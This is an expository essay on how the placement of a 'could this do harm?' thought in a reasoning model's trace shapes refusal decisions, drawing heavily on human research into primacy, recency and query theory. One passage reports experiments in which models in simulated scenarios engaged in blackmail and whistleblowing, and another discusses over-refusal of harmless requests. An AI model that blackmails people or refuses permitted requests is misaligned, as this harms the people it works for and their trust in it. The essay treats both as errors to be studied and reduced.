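# How the position of a consideration in a chain of reasoning shapes the final decision

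## What position means in a chain of reasoning

A chain of reasoning is a series of considerations that a person or machine works through to reach a decision. The order of the considerations can change the decision even if their content stays the same. Psychologists have studied such order effects in people since at least the 1940s. The question now also arises for reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. For safety, the most important consideration is "could this do harm?". A model may write that thought at the start, middle or end of its reasoning, several times or never, and whether it helps or refuses may depend on the placement.

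Suppose a user asks a reasoning model which household cleaning products should never be mixed, and why. One chain might begin with "Could this do harm?", continue with the facts that some mixtures give off poisonous gas and that manufacturers print the same warnings on the bottles, and end with a list. Another might begin with the list, covering bleach and ammonia, then bleach and acidic cleaners, and the danger of each pair, with "Could this do harm?" only in the last line before the answer. The question is worded the same way in both chains, but it applies to a bare request in the first and to a nearly finished draft in the second. Either chain could end in a useful answer or a refusal.

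### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software running the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The text between the user's request and the final answer is the reasoning trace, and the part of the trace already written at any moment is the prefix. Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, write the process as a product of probabilities, which in simplified notation is:

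P(trace, answer | request) = ∏ₖ P(stepₖ | request, step₁ … stepₖ₋₁) × P(answer | request, trace)

The sign ∏ means that the terms for all the steps are multiplied together. Strictly, a step is a single token, though it is often easier to treat each sentence as a step.

A safety thought at the start of the chain is part of the prefix for every later step, so it can affect all of them, while one at the end can affect only the answer. But an earlier thought does not always influence the outcome more, because attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, may give little weight to a sentence thousands of tokens back.

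Since each token is a random draw, one request can produce many different traces. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) therefore argues that researchers should study the whole distribution of traces a model might write rather than a single trace. They can do this by resampling, which means cutting a trace at a chosen point, generating the rest many times, and counting how often each outcome occurs. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) did this sentence by sentence, with 100 continuations from each cut. The share of correct answers spiked or dipped at sentences where the reasoning changed course.

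For a yes-or-no decision, the effect of a sentence is the rate of "yes" in continuations that start just after it minus the rate in those that start just before it. If 30 of 100 continuations end in refusal when they start before a safety thought, and 55 of 100 when they start after it, the thought raised the refusal rate by 25 percentage points at that position. Macar and colleagues point out that a model often writes a removed thought again further on, so some of the 100 "before" continuations will contain the same safety thought a few sentences later. The 25 points therefore compare having the thought now with perhaps having it later, and may understate the difference between having it and never having it.

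### Three meanings of position

Researchers use "position" to mean where information appears in the prompt, where a thought appears in the reasoning trace, or when the decision becomes fixed. Evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

Position in the prompt is the easiest to control, because the experimenter writes the prompt. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models ten experimental results bearing on a biological hypothesis and asked how probable the hypothesis was. The models had all ten results before they wrote anything. One result was strong evidence, which appeared first, fourth, seventh or tenth. The other nine were neutral filler in a constant order.

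Placement is a thought's position in the trace, which comes after the request. The thought may be the model's own, or an experimenter may insert a safety reminder, a short instruction or request to consider harm. Macar and colleagues tried to deter models from blackmail and whistleblowing in simulated scenarios by adding sentences of doubt or ethical concern to their traces. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other traces had almost no effect. The researchers also used resampling to find sentences of similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point. These had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behaviour entirely. When an inserted reminder has little effect, the cause may therefore be a poor fit with the surrounding text as much as bad placement.

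The moment of decision is harder to see, since a model can be very likely to refuse long before it writes "I can't help with that". A chat model that answers immediately has to decide at the boundary between prompt and response. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a reasoning model could decide when it reads the request, anywhere in the trace, or when it moves from the trace to the answer. They generated five traces for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, and five answers from each trace. In all four open models they tested, the outcome varied much less among answers from one trace than among answers from different traces. So for many requests, the decision is not settled when the model reads the prompt.

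Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues define this moment exactly and call it commitment. For each prefix, they take the probability of every possible answer, averaged over all the ways the trace could continue. Commitment is the earliest point from which one answer's probability stays at or above a threshold, such as 0.8, until the end of the trace. Dividing the position of that point by the length of the trace gives a number between 0 and 1, where a low number means the outcome was settled early. If no answer meets this condition, the trace has no commitment point.

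A safety reminder inserted after commitment may often come too late to change the decision, but the definition of commitment does not guarantee this. Commitment describes the continuations the model would write by itself, and the reminder may be a sentence that hardly any of them contain. Whether it can still reverse the decision has to be tested by experiment.

### What order-independence would look like

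Showing that order distorts a judgment requires a standard that order doesn't affect, and the usual one is Bayesian updating. It expresses belief as odds, and each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a hypothesis starts at even odds, 1 to 1, and two independent pieces of evidence have likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/2. The odds go from 1 to 4 and then to 2 in one order, and from 1 to 1/2 and then to 2 in the other. Both orders end at 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. If the pieces are not independent, the ratio for the second depends on the first, but the product is still the same in either order.

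The philosopher Georgi Gardiner calls the general principle the commutativity of evidence, and shows in a paper of that name how easily a reasonable-looking rule can break it. In one example, Anna thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a film is on tonight. She consults two equally reliable friends, one who puts the probability at 0.1 and one who puts it at 0.9, and each time moves to the midpoint between her current view and the friend's. If she hears the doubtful friend first, she moves to 0.3 and then to 0.6. If she hears the confident friend first, she moves to 0.7 and then to 0.4. The last opinion makes up half of the result, while her starting view and the other opinion make up a quarter each. Averaging all three numbers at once would give 0.5 in either order.

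Anna's rule produces recency, in which what comes last has more influence on the outcome. The opposite is primacy, in which what comes first has more influence. Human judgment shows both, depending on the task.

The order of evidence also affects language models' judgments, though Igoe and colleagues found only small effects in current frontier models. They measured belief in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so a likelihood ratio of 4 adds about 6 decibans. When Qwen3, an open model, answered without a reasoning trace, the same strong result raised its belief by 0.69 decibans more in first place than in later places, which makes the odds about 17 per cent higher. Claude Opus 5 slightly favoured later places, by 0.27 decibans, and GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear effect. Writing out a trace reduced the preference for first place by about half a deciban, both in Qwen3 and in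 a version that the team had trained further, although the estimate for the original Qwen3 is imprecise.

These numbers are reassuring about position in the prompt, at least when the evidence comes as tidy summaries of experiments. We can't conclude much from them about position in a reasoning trace, where the model also has to produce the considerations it weighs.

### Steering and weighting

A thought can affect a decision through how much it counts, which can be called weighting, or by changing which thoughts come after it, which can be called steering. The average that defines commitment shows where each of them enters:

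P(refuse | request, prefix) = Σ P(continuation | request, prefix) × P(refuse | request, prefix, continuation)

The sum is over every possible continuation of the trace. Steering changes the probability of a continuation, while weighting changes the probability of refusal given the complete trace.

Some invented numbers for the cleaning question make the difference concrete. Suppose that after "Could this do harm?" the model goes on to consider either why people ask such things or how someone might misuse the gas. Suppose also that it refuses 10 per cent of the time after thinking about purpose and 90 per cent of the time after thinking about misuse, wherever the safety thought stood. With the thought at the start, let half of the continuations go each way, which gives a refusal rate of 50 per cent. With the thought after a list of warnings, let nine in ten turn to purpose, and the rate drops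 to 18 per cent. No consideration counted for more in one order than in the other. (The direction is as invented as the numbers. A draft full of poisonous gases could equally well turn the model towards misuse.)

This is why a chain of reasoning can depend on order without any error in weighing. Gardiner's principle applies when the total evidence is the same, but these two chains contain different evidence because they share a safety thought and differ in what follows it. An ideal reasoner with unlimited time would work through every relevant consideration and reach the same decision from any starting point, but actual reasoners stop after a few. *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2016) makes a similar argument about people, who come close to the Bayesian ideal when given the possible explanations but deviate systematically when they must think of the explanations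 themselves. The paper proposes that this happens because people sample only a few of the possibilities.

Macar and colleagues found something like steering in a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, for example that a professor favoured that answer. For 40 questions on which the hint worked, they took a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint from the prompt, supplied the opening sentences of the trace, and generated the rest 100 times. The more of the old trace they supplied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. Across their traces, the word "Wait", a common sign that a model is about to reconsider, was 30 per cent rarer when the prompt contained a hint. The hint had changed what the model wrote, including how often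 it reconsidered. But the hint was in the prompt, so this is only indirect evidence about the effect of a safety thought inside the trace.

Steering can still lead to a bad decision if the thoughts that mattered never came up. But when two orders lead to different decisions, we have to look at the decisions themselves to tell which was worse.

### Two ways to be wrong

A model that can help or refuse can make two kinds of mistake. The harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate (ASR), is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. The over-refusal rate (ORR) is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Refusing the cleaning question would be an over-refusal. Giving instructions to someone who has announced a plan to gas a neighbour would be harmful compliance.

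A model's rates of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and harmful compliance have to be measured separately. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26 per cent of harmless requests but complied harmfully with 29.71 per cent of harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70 per cent of harmless requests and complied harmfully with 11.70 per cent of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1 per cent, so a low rate of one does not require a high rate of the other. I would not rely on the exact figures, because these models are well behind the current frontier and the two AI judges that graded the responses agreed much less about harmful compliance than about over-refusal.

 

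The near-zero correlation is across different models. Within a single model, a change in one rate can easily come with a change in the other, which is the main difficulty in judging a safety reminder. For example, across 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, a reminder might cut harmful compliance from 20 to 10 but raise over-refusal from 5 to 25. Counting only the harmful requests would miss that the model may simply be refusing more of everything, without getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart. If the same reminder in another position made the same cut and left over-refusal at 5, the model's judgment would have improved.

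Some researchers merge the two rates into one score. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports refusals on a harmful set and on 500 harmless requests, and combines them in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall here is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and precision is the share of its refusals that fall on harmful requests. F1 penalises over-refusal, but sometimes only slightly. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a model that refused everything would still score about 0.67 (recall 1, precision 1/2). F1 also doesn't show which of the two mistakes a model is making, so the separate rates are a better guide to whether a placement has made decisions sounder.

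## How the order of evidence sways human judgment

To study order effects, researchers usually give two groups the same material in opposite orders and compare their judgments. Much of the theory is about predicting when primacy or recency will appear. The researchers nearly always supply the considerations, so the results apply less directly to people who have to think of their own.

### Persuasion, first impressions and delay

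In 1925 Frederick Hansen Lund gave college students a text arguing one side of a controversial issue, then a text arguing the other. The first text had more influence on their opinions, whichever side it took. Psychologists generally accepted this "law of primacy in persuasion" until 1950, when Cromwell reported that later arguments had more effect. Carl Hovland's group at Yale then took up the question in a 1957 book, *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. According to the encyclopedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies from this period found primacy, others found recency, and some found no order effect.

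In the best-known case of primacy, from *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) read students a list of one person's traits and asked them to describe that person. One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another heard the same words in reverse. Students who heard the good traits first tended to describe an able person whose faults were forgivable or even useful, while those who heard the bad traits first tended to describe someone whose faults got in the way of his abilities. Asch then read 24 new students the reversed list, had them write a description, and read them the original list. Fourteen said their impression changed. Ten said it did not, and some explained that they had waited for the whole list before making up their minds.

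Asch thought that the first words set the direction of an impression, and that listeners then interpret later words to fit it. One student took "impulsive" as a sign of imagination when it followed "intelligent" and "industrious", but as a sign of hastiness once the list included the unfavourable traits. The surrounding words thus affect how a word is interpreted more than how much it counts.

Another of Asch's experiments shows how hard it can be to undo a direction. He split the six traits into a favourable half and an unfavourable half, and presented them to 52 students as descriptions of two different people. After the students had described both, he told them that the two were one person. 32 of them had difficulty forming a single impression, compared with 9 of the 24 students who had heard all six traits together from the start.

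A late item can still outweigh earlier ones if it is striking enough. When Asch put "evasive" at the end of an otherwise favourable list, some listeners gave it little weight or ignored it, while one reported that it "changed my entire idea of the person". But overall, the list tended to produce a better impression in this order than in reverse.

Later research supports only a modest version of Asch's primacy effect. Sullivan's *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation* (2019) tested whether the effect arises because listeners assume that speakers mention the most important things first. It found a small primacy effect but no evidence for that explanation, according to *Forming impressions of personality*, FORRT's record of attempts to replicate Asch's work. Primacy may also be limited to verbal descriptions. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) reports preregistered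 analyses of how people judged others' actual behaviour. The judges' overall impressions were more closely tied to what they saw in later situations than in earlier ones.

The effect of order also depends on timing. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes a 1959 study in which Norman Miller and Donald Campbell edited the transcript of a damages trial over a defective vaporizer so that each side's material formed a single block. The second block came either immediately after the first or a week later, and people gave their judgment either immediately after the second block or a week later. Primacy appeared when the blocks ran together and the judgment came a week later. Recency appeared when a week separated the blocks and people judged immediately after the second. The other two combinations produced no clear order effect.

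Forgetting partly explains this. When a week separates the two blocks, the second is fresh and the first has faded, which favours the second. If people read both together and judge a week later, both have faded about equally and the second loses its advantage. But forgetting does not explain why the first block then has more influence. Miller and Campbell also tested what people remembered, and memory did not account for the shift in opinion.

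### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model meant to predict when each effect would occur. It treats judgment as a running belief that a person adjusts with each new piece of evidence:

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k[s(x_k) − R]

- S_k is the strength of belief, from 0 to 1, after the kth piece of evidence.
- S_(k−1) is the belief just before it, which serves as the anchor.
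- s(x_k) is the person's own rating of the kth piece of evidence, x_k.
- R is the reference point against which the person compares that rating.
- w_k is the weight of the adjustment, from 0 to 1.

The reference point, R, depends on the task. In estimation mode, R is the current belief, so the person moves part of the way from that belief to the new one. Gardiner's Anna, who moved to the midpoint each time a friend gave an opinion, followed this rule with a fixed weight of one half. In evaluation mode, the person judges whether each item counts for or against a hypothesis. R is 0, and ratings run from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for).

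The weight depends on the current belief:

- For evidence against the hypothesis, w_k = α × S_(k−1).
- For evidence in favour, w_k = β × (1 − S_(k−1)).

Here α and β, both between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn call the result a contrast effect, in which a stronger belief loses more to negative information and gains less from positive information (summarised in Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*).

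Suppose a juror starts with a belief of 0.5 that a defendant is guilty and is fully sensitive to evidence (α = β = 1). A prosecution witness's testimony is rated +0.6 and an alibi is rated −0.6. If the testimony comes first, its weight is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so belief rises by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to 0.8. The alibi then has a weight of 0.8, so belief falls by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to 0.32. If the alibi comes first, belief falls to 0.2. The testimony then has a weight of 0.8, so belief rises by 0.48 to 0.68. In both orders, the juror ends up leaning toward the later item. A Bayesian juror who considered the two items independent and equally strong would end at 0.5 either way.

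If the positive item has strength p and the negative item has strength n, the final belief is higher by α × β × p × n when the positive item comes last than when it comes first. In the example, this gap is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the difference between 0.68 and 0.32. The gap does not depend on the starting belief, but it shrinks with lower sensitivity, falling to 0.09 when α and β are both one half.

When all the evidence points the same way, its order has no effect. With full sensitivity, an item of +0.6 leaves 40 per cent of the remaining doubt, and one of +0.3 leaves 70 per cent. A doubt of 0.5 therefore shrinks to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14 in either order. Negative items shrink belief in the same way. Order matters when the evidence is mixed because some items multiply the doubt while others multiply the belief.

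All this assumes that people revise their belief after every item. If they make one judgment at the end, the model has the first item set the anchor, and people combine the rest into a single adjustment. That gives the first item extra influence. But complex items are hard to hold in mind together, so people may revise as they go even when nobody asks for an opinion until the end. In a long series, people also become less sensitive to new evidence as they tire or grow more settled in their view. The model's predictions for mixed evidence are therefore:

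| Evidence | Judgment after each item | One judgment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short series of simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short series of complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series | A pull towards primacy | A pull towards primacy |

### Testing the model

Researchers have often tested these predictions on auditors, because auditors collect evidence piece by piece and update their view of a company's accounts as they go. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied the model to their work. *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) described recency as a known result when auditors evaluate a short series of complex, mixed evidence, and its experiment suggested that audit experience reduces the effect.

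The model also predicts the size of the recency effect well. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), people showed recency when the evidence conflicted, and the effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in subjective value. That fits the product p × n, which grows as either item becomes stronger. Recency also persisted after training designed to help people understand the task, so confusion about the instructions probably wasn't the only cause.

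Primacy also appears when people give a judgment only at the end. Experiments with trait words had consistently found it under that condition, and *Number averaging behavior* found it again when people averaged a series of numbers. A number doesn't change its meaning in the way "impulsive" does, so the shift in meaning that Asch proposed can't be the only source of primacy.

Results for longer series are less consistent and differ between tasks. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* describes a typical experiment on causal learning, in which a cause makes an effect more likely in the first half of the cases and less likely in the second, or the reverse. The overall relation is zero, so a positive or negative final judgment shows which half had more influence. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* describes an experiment by López and colleagues in which the later cases had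 more influence, and one by Yates and Curley on a related task in which the earlier cases did.

Group averages can also hide large differences between people. Sarnoff found that people's final beliefs were close to the statistical benchmark on average, and that only a quarter to a third of participants were sensitive to order. These participants overreacted to the latest signal when it conflicted with what they already believed. People also formed more extreme beliefs from signals shown one at a time than from a summary of the same information. Presenting evidence one piece at a time can therefore distort a judgment even when the order of the pieces has no effect.

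Recency on its own is weak evidence for this particular model, because other models produce it as well. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* attributes it to people giving too little weight to their prior belief. The idea is easiest to see in log odds, where Bayesian updating is simple addition:

new log odds = ω₁ × old log odds + ω₂ × log likelihood ratio of the new evidence

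A Bayesian gives full weight to both earlier conclusions (ω₁ = 1) and new evidence (ω₂ = 1). If ω₁ is 0.9, each update reduces the weight of everything learned so far by a tenth. After eight draws of coloured beads from a hidden box, the first draw carries 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, of the weight of the last. Changing ω₂ makes a person more or less responsive to all the evidence but does not create an order effect. On this account, correcting for recency requires giving more weight to earlier conclusions, and telling people to be more cautious about new evidence would not be enough.

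Trueblood and Busemeyer (2010), in *A Comparison of the Belief-Adjustment Model and the Quantum Inference Model*, consider another rival to the belief-adjustment model, one that uses the mathematics of quantum probability. In this model, taking in one piece of evidence changes the state that the next piece acts on, so the same two pieces can give different results in different orders. The mathematics does not require quantum physics in the brain.

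### Moral judgments

Moral judgments can depend on the order of facts within a case or the order of the cases themselves. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, tested the order of facts by telling people what someone intended and what the outcome was, in either order. People relied more on whichever they learned last. A second experiment asked how wrong an act was and how much punishment it deserved. The order of the questions affected judgments of punishment but not of wrongness, perhaps because the punishment question is more ambiguous.

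Most research on the order of cases uses the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and someone can divert it to a sidetrack where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push one person into the boxcar's path. Most people approve of diverting the boxcar and disapprove of pushing. But people who judge Push first judge Switch more harshly, while those who judge Switch first still oppose pushing.

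Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested whether professional philosophers could resist this effect and found that they could not. Fifty-four per cent of philosophers rated the two acts as morally equivalent when Switch came first, compared with 73 per cent when Push came first. The figures for other academics were 55 and 71 per cent.

The order also seemed to change the philosophers' principles. After the cases, the researchers asked about the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than doing so as a side effect. The doctrine offers a reason to treat Push and Switch differently. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed it after seeing Switch first, but only 46 per cent after seeing Push first. The gap grew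 to 70 against 28 per cent when the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, favoured the same answer.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) repeated the test in a larger study of 497 philosophers and 921 other academics, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They again found that order mainly affected Switch. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), its average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Push's average moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. Philosophers who specialised in ethics were no more stable than the rest.

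Reflection did not help either. The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the others. They were less likely to rate the two acts as equivalent, but order affected them just as much. Because the required wait was short, the result is better evidence about brief instructions to reflect than about long deliberation.

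The larger study did not replicate the effect on principles. In it, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect when Switch came first and 62 per cent when it came second. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, which was too few for a proper comparison, so the earlier result remains uncertain.

An order effect on ratings of the second case may not be an error, because people have more to go on than they had for the first. Push might give them a good reason to reconsider Switch. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* cites one such explanation, in which people update their beliefs unevenly in response to new evidence, and another in which the causal structure of one dilemma carries over to the next. By the time people judge the principle, however, everyone has seen every case, so a lasting difference is much harder to defend, and that part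 of the finding failed to replicate.

### When the first item wins and when the last does

Primacy is most likely when people make a single judgment after a short series of simple items, especially if the first item shapes how they understand the rest. A long series can also favour primacy because people's attention fades. A delay before the judgment can do the same if the messages came close together. Stating an early opinion may have a similar effect. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict, which influenced their final one. The trolley results fit this pattern, since people record a judgment of the first case before they see the second and may want to be consistent.

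Recency effects are most likely when people revise a single belief after each item, when the items conflict, and when the items are too complex to hold in mind together. They are also more likely when a long gap separates the messages and people judge immediately after the last one. If all the evidence supports the same conclusion and people revise as they go, order should make little difference.

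If several reasons to go ahead have built up a strong belief that an act is fine, the contrast effect gives a later worry about harm more force than it would have had at the start. But if those reasons have already settled how the person understands the situation, the worry may be treated like "evasive" at the end of Asch's favourable list, which some listeners explained away and others let change their whole impression.

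## How the order of a person's own thoughts and the timing of reminders matter

Someone deciding whether to spend or save money usually has to think of the reasons themselves, as a reasoning model does when it writes a trace. The first reasons can affect which others they think of and how they interpret new information.

### Query theory

Johnson, Häubl and Keinan introduced query theory in *Aspects of endowment* (2007). They started from the idea that people often have no preference until they have to choose, and then build one from memory. Columbia Business School's *Query Theory and Aspect Listing* gives the example of choosing between a $40 gift card today and a $45 card in a week. A person might first think of a book they want to read now, or first think that they need nothing yet and may as well wait for the extra $5.

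Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, set out the theory as four steps:

1. The person breaks the decision into separate questions, or queries, such as "Why take it now?" and "Why wait for more?"
2. They search memory for answers to one query before the other. They usually start with reasons for the status quo, meaning whatever they will get if they change nothing.
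3. The first search makes the second less productive, because recalling some items makes competing items temporarily harder to recall. Memory researchers call this output interference.
4. The choice follows the balance of the reasons that came to mind.

Suppose a person can think of four reasons for either side if they consider it first, but only two if they consider it second. They end up with four reasons to two in favour of the side they considered first. This is steering rather than weighting, because each reason counts equally.

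### Reversing the order of reasons

In their 2007 experiments, Johnson and his co-authors studied the endowment effect, in which people who own something ask more for it than others will pay. *Memory retrieval processes help explain the incumbency advantage* (Spälti, Brandt and Zeelenberg, 2017) reports that people selling a mug first thought of things that made it valuable, while buyers first thought of things that lowered its value. The price gap narrowed when people considered these in the opposite order.

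Weber and colleagues applied the same method to delayed rewards. They told half of their 176 volunteers that they might receive a $50 gift certificate that day, but could choose a larger one in three months. They told the rest that they might receive a $75 certificate in three months, but could choose a smaller one that day. Both groups were trading money against time, but people usually demand much more money to accept a delay than they will give up to avoid one.

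The measure was the discount factor:

δ = (x₁ / x₂)^(1/t)

Here x₁ is the amount today that a person considers as good as x₂ after t years. For a wait of a quarter of a year, the ratio is raised to the fourth power. A value of 1 means no impatience, and lower values mean more impatience. The average was 0.34 when people considered delaying the certificate and 0.57 when they considered speeding it up.

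The volunteers had typed out their thoughts before choosing. Reasons to take the money now appeared earlier in the lists of those considering a delay, and made up 39 per cent of their thoughts, compared with 28 per cent in the other group. Adjusting for these differences reduced the estimated effect of the wording by only about a quarter.

People might also have chosen first and then listed thoughts to justify the choice. In a second experiment, researchers therefore told 112 new volunteers which option to list reasons for first. Half gave reasons for the default and then the alternative, as people tend to do unprompted, and half did the reverse. The table converts the discount factors into the amount today that people valued as much as $100 in three months.

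| Decision | Reasons for the default first | Reasons for the alternative first |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to delay the certificate | $73 (δ = 0.28) | $80 (δ = 0.41) |
| Whether to speed it up | $89 (δ = 0.63) | $83 (δ = 0.48) |

Reversing the order cut the gap from about $16 to about $3, which was no longer statistically significant. But the gap did not reverse, as it should have if the order of the listed reasons were its only cause. Weber and colleagues suggest that people may have silently gone through the queries in their usual order despite the instructions. The same problem could affect anyone who adds a thought to a line of thinking already under way.

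A third experiment tested for the suppression directly. After choosing, people judged as quickly as they could whether someone had written each of a series of short statements about a decision like theirs. Those who had considered a delay were faster than the other group to recognise reasons for taking the money now, and slower to recognise reasons for waiting. This fits output interference, although the researchers note that difficulty in switching between tasks could produce the same pattern.

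The effect also appeared in later studies of other decisions. Hardisty and Weber (2011), in *Asymmetric Discounting of Gains and Losses*, again removed the difference between delaying and speeding up an outcome by reversing the order of people's thoughts, for both gains and losses. Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, studied a well-known problem in which people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble with lives at stake. People tend to prefer the certain outcome when the problem describes lives saved, and the gamble when it describes lives lost. Changing which arguments people thought of first weakened this shift in preference.

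*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 27 papers. Changing the order of queries reduced the effect of a decision's wording from 0.92 to 0.39 standard deviations, so order made a large difference, but more than two fifths of the effect remained. Johnson and Weber are two of the paper's four authors, which makes tests by other groups especially useful.

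Spälti and colleagues tested whether the order of people's thoughts affects their preference for candidates already in office. Their 427 participants read about two candidates for mayor, one labelled the incumbent. Participants who listed their thoughts freely preferred the incumbent by 0.75 standard deviations. The preference was 1.48 standard deviations among those told to give two reasons for the incumbent and then two for the challenger, and 0.49 among those told to do the reverse. The difference between the two instructed groups is therefore larger than the effect of reversing people's usual order of thought, because part of it comes from strengthening that order.

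Because both instructed groups had to give two reasons for each side, a shortage of reasons for the second candidate can't easily explain the difference. The early reasons may have been better or counted for more. The researchers excluded 100 people who had ignored the instructions, more than a quarter of those who received them. People who found it hardest to begin with the challenger may have been the incumbent's strongest supporters, and dropping them would make the reversal look more effective than it was.

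### How an early favourite changes the reading of later information

Query theory is about reasons that people retrieve from memory, but an early preference can also change how they interpret information from other people. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, found that people interpreted new information in favour of an option they already preferred. They also did this when they began with no preference and started to lean one way during the task. Both distortions were larger than the one that appeared after people had chosen, when they might want to justify their choice.

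Miller, DeKay and colleagues show how researchers measure this in *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* (2013). Students chose between two gambles after seeing five facts about them, one at a time. In one pair, the first gamble offered a larger prize ($32 against $20) and the second a lower chance of losing money (12 per cent against 23 per cent). These were the two strongest facts, and the experimenters randomly chose which came first and which came fourth. After each fact, the students rated which gamble that fact alone favoured and said which gamble was ahead overall. A separate group rated the same facts without choosing, to provide a baseline.

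On a nine-point scale, the students rated later facts about 0.4 points closer to the early leader than the baseline ratings. The odds of choosing a gamble were about 4.6 times as high when its strong fact came first. The distorted ratings accounted for a little over half of that effect, measured in log odds. The pattern was similar when the stakes were songs, air miles, votes or years of a patient's life.

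Russo explains in *Bayesian Updating vs. Information Distortion* that, by the Bayesian standard, it is a mistake to let a prior belief change how strong new evidence seems, because the two should contribute independently. As an invented example, suppose a person starts from even odds, and one fact multiplies the odds in favour of option A by 4 while another multiplies them by 1/4, so that they should cancel out. Suppose the person also shifts the second fact they see by a factor of 1.5 towards whichever option is ahead. If the fact favouring A comes first, the odds go to 4 and then to 4 × 0.375 = 1.5, a probability of 60 per cent. If it comes second, the odds go to 1/4 and then to 1/4 × 2.67 = 0.67, a probability of 40 per cent.

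Real effects can be at least this large. In the review *Predecisional Information Distortion*, DeKay (2015) reports that changing the order of information typically shifts the share of people choosing an option by 20 to 30 percentage points. People even distort facts that can't distinguish the options. When the interiors of two apartments were described identically, participants still thought the description favoured the apartment they were already leaning towards. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) found a similar bias when people evaluated a single option, which is closer to deciding whether to grant a request.

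These results conflict with the belief-adjustment model, which predicts recency when people judge a short series of mixed evidence item by item. Miller's students judged evidence this way but showed primacy. Asking for ratings along the way probably didn't cause the primacy, because removing those questions in another experiment did not significantly change the final choices. The type of judgment may matter, since studies in which physicians judged the likelihood of a diagnosis found recency or no order effect. But DeKay points out that the physicians also answered more questions about the later evidence, which may have emphasized it.

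An early favourite seems to change how people weigh information more than what they look for. In three studies, *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* found no preference for supportive information before a choice, but did find that people evaluated the information they had gathered in favour of their preferred option. Someone inclined to help may therefore read a worrying detail as innocent, while someone who starts out suspicious may do the opposite. Raising harm first could reduce the first kind of error but increase the second.

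### Remedies and considering the opposite

People have trouble noticing this distortion in themselves. In *Choosing an inferior alternative*, Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006) used early information to lead people towards an option that was worse by their own standards. Those who chose it were unaware of the distortion and just as confident as those who chose the better option. Trying harder does not seem to be enough to prevent the bias, since DeKay reports that it persists when people are paid for accuracy. In the experiment by Miller and colleagues, it shrank over four similar decisions but did not disappear.

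Keeping the earlier facts on the screen increased the distortion. Miller and colleagues think that seeing the facts again strengthened the early preference. This is a reason to be cautious about reasoning traces, where all the earlier thoughts also remain available, but we can't infer how models behave from an effect in people.

Changing the structure of the task has worked better. In *Leader-Driven Primacy*, Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006) showed that the order of product information could bias choices between two brands, even towards an inferior one. The effect on choice disappeared when people read everything about one option on one page and everything about the other on the next. DeKay also describes an experiment in which people considered the possible features in detail before they saw the options. They had decided how good each feature was before they had a favourite, and they did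 not distort those evaluations later.

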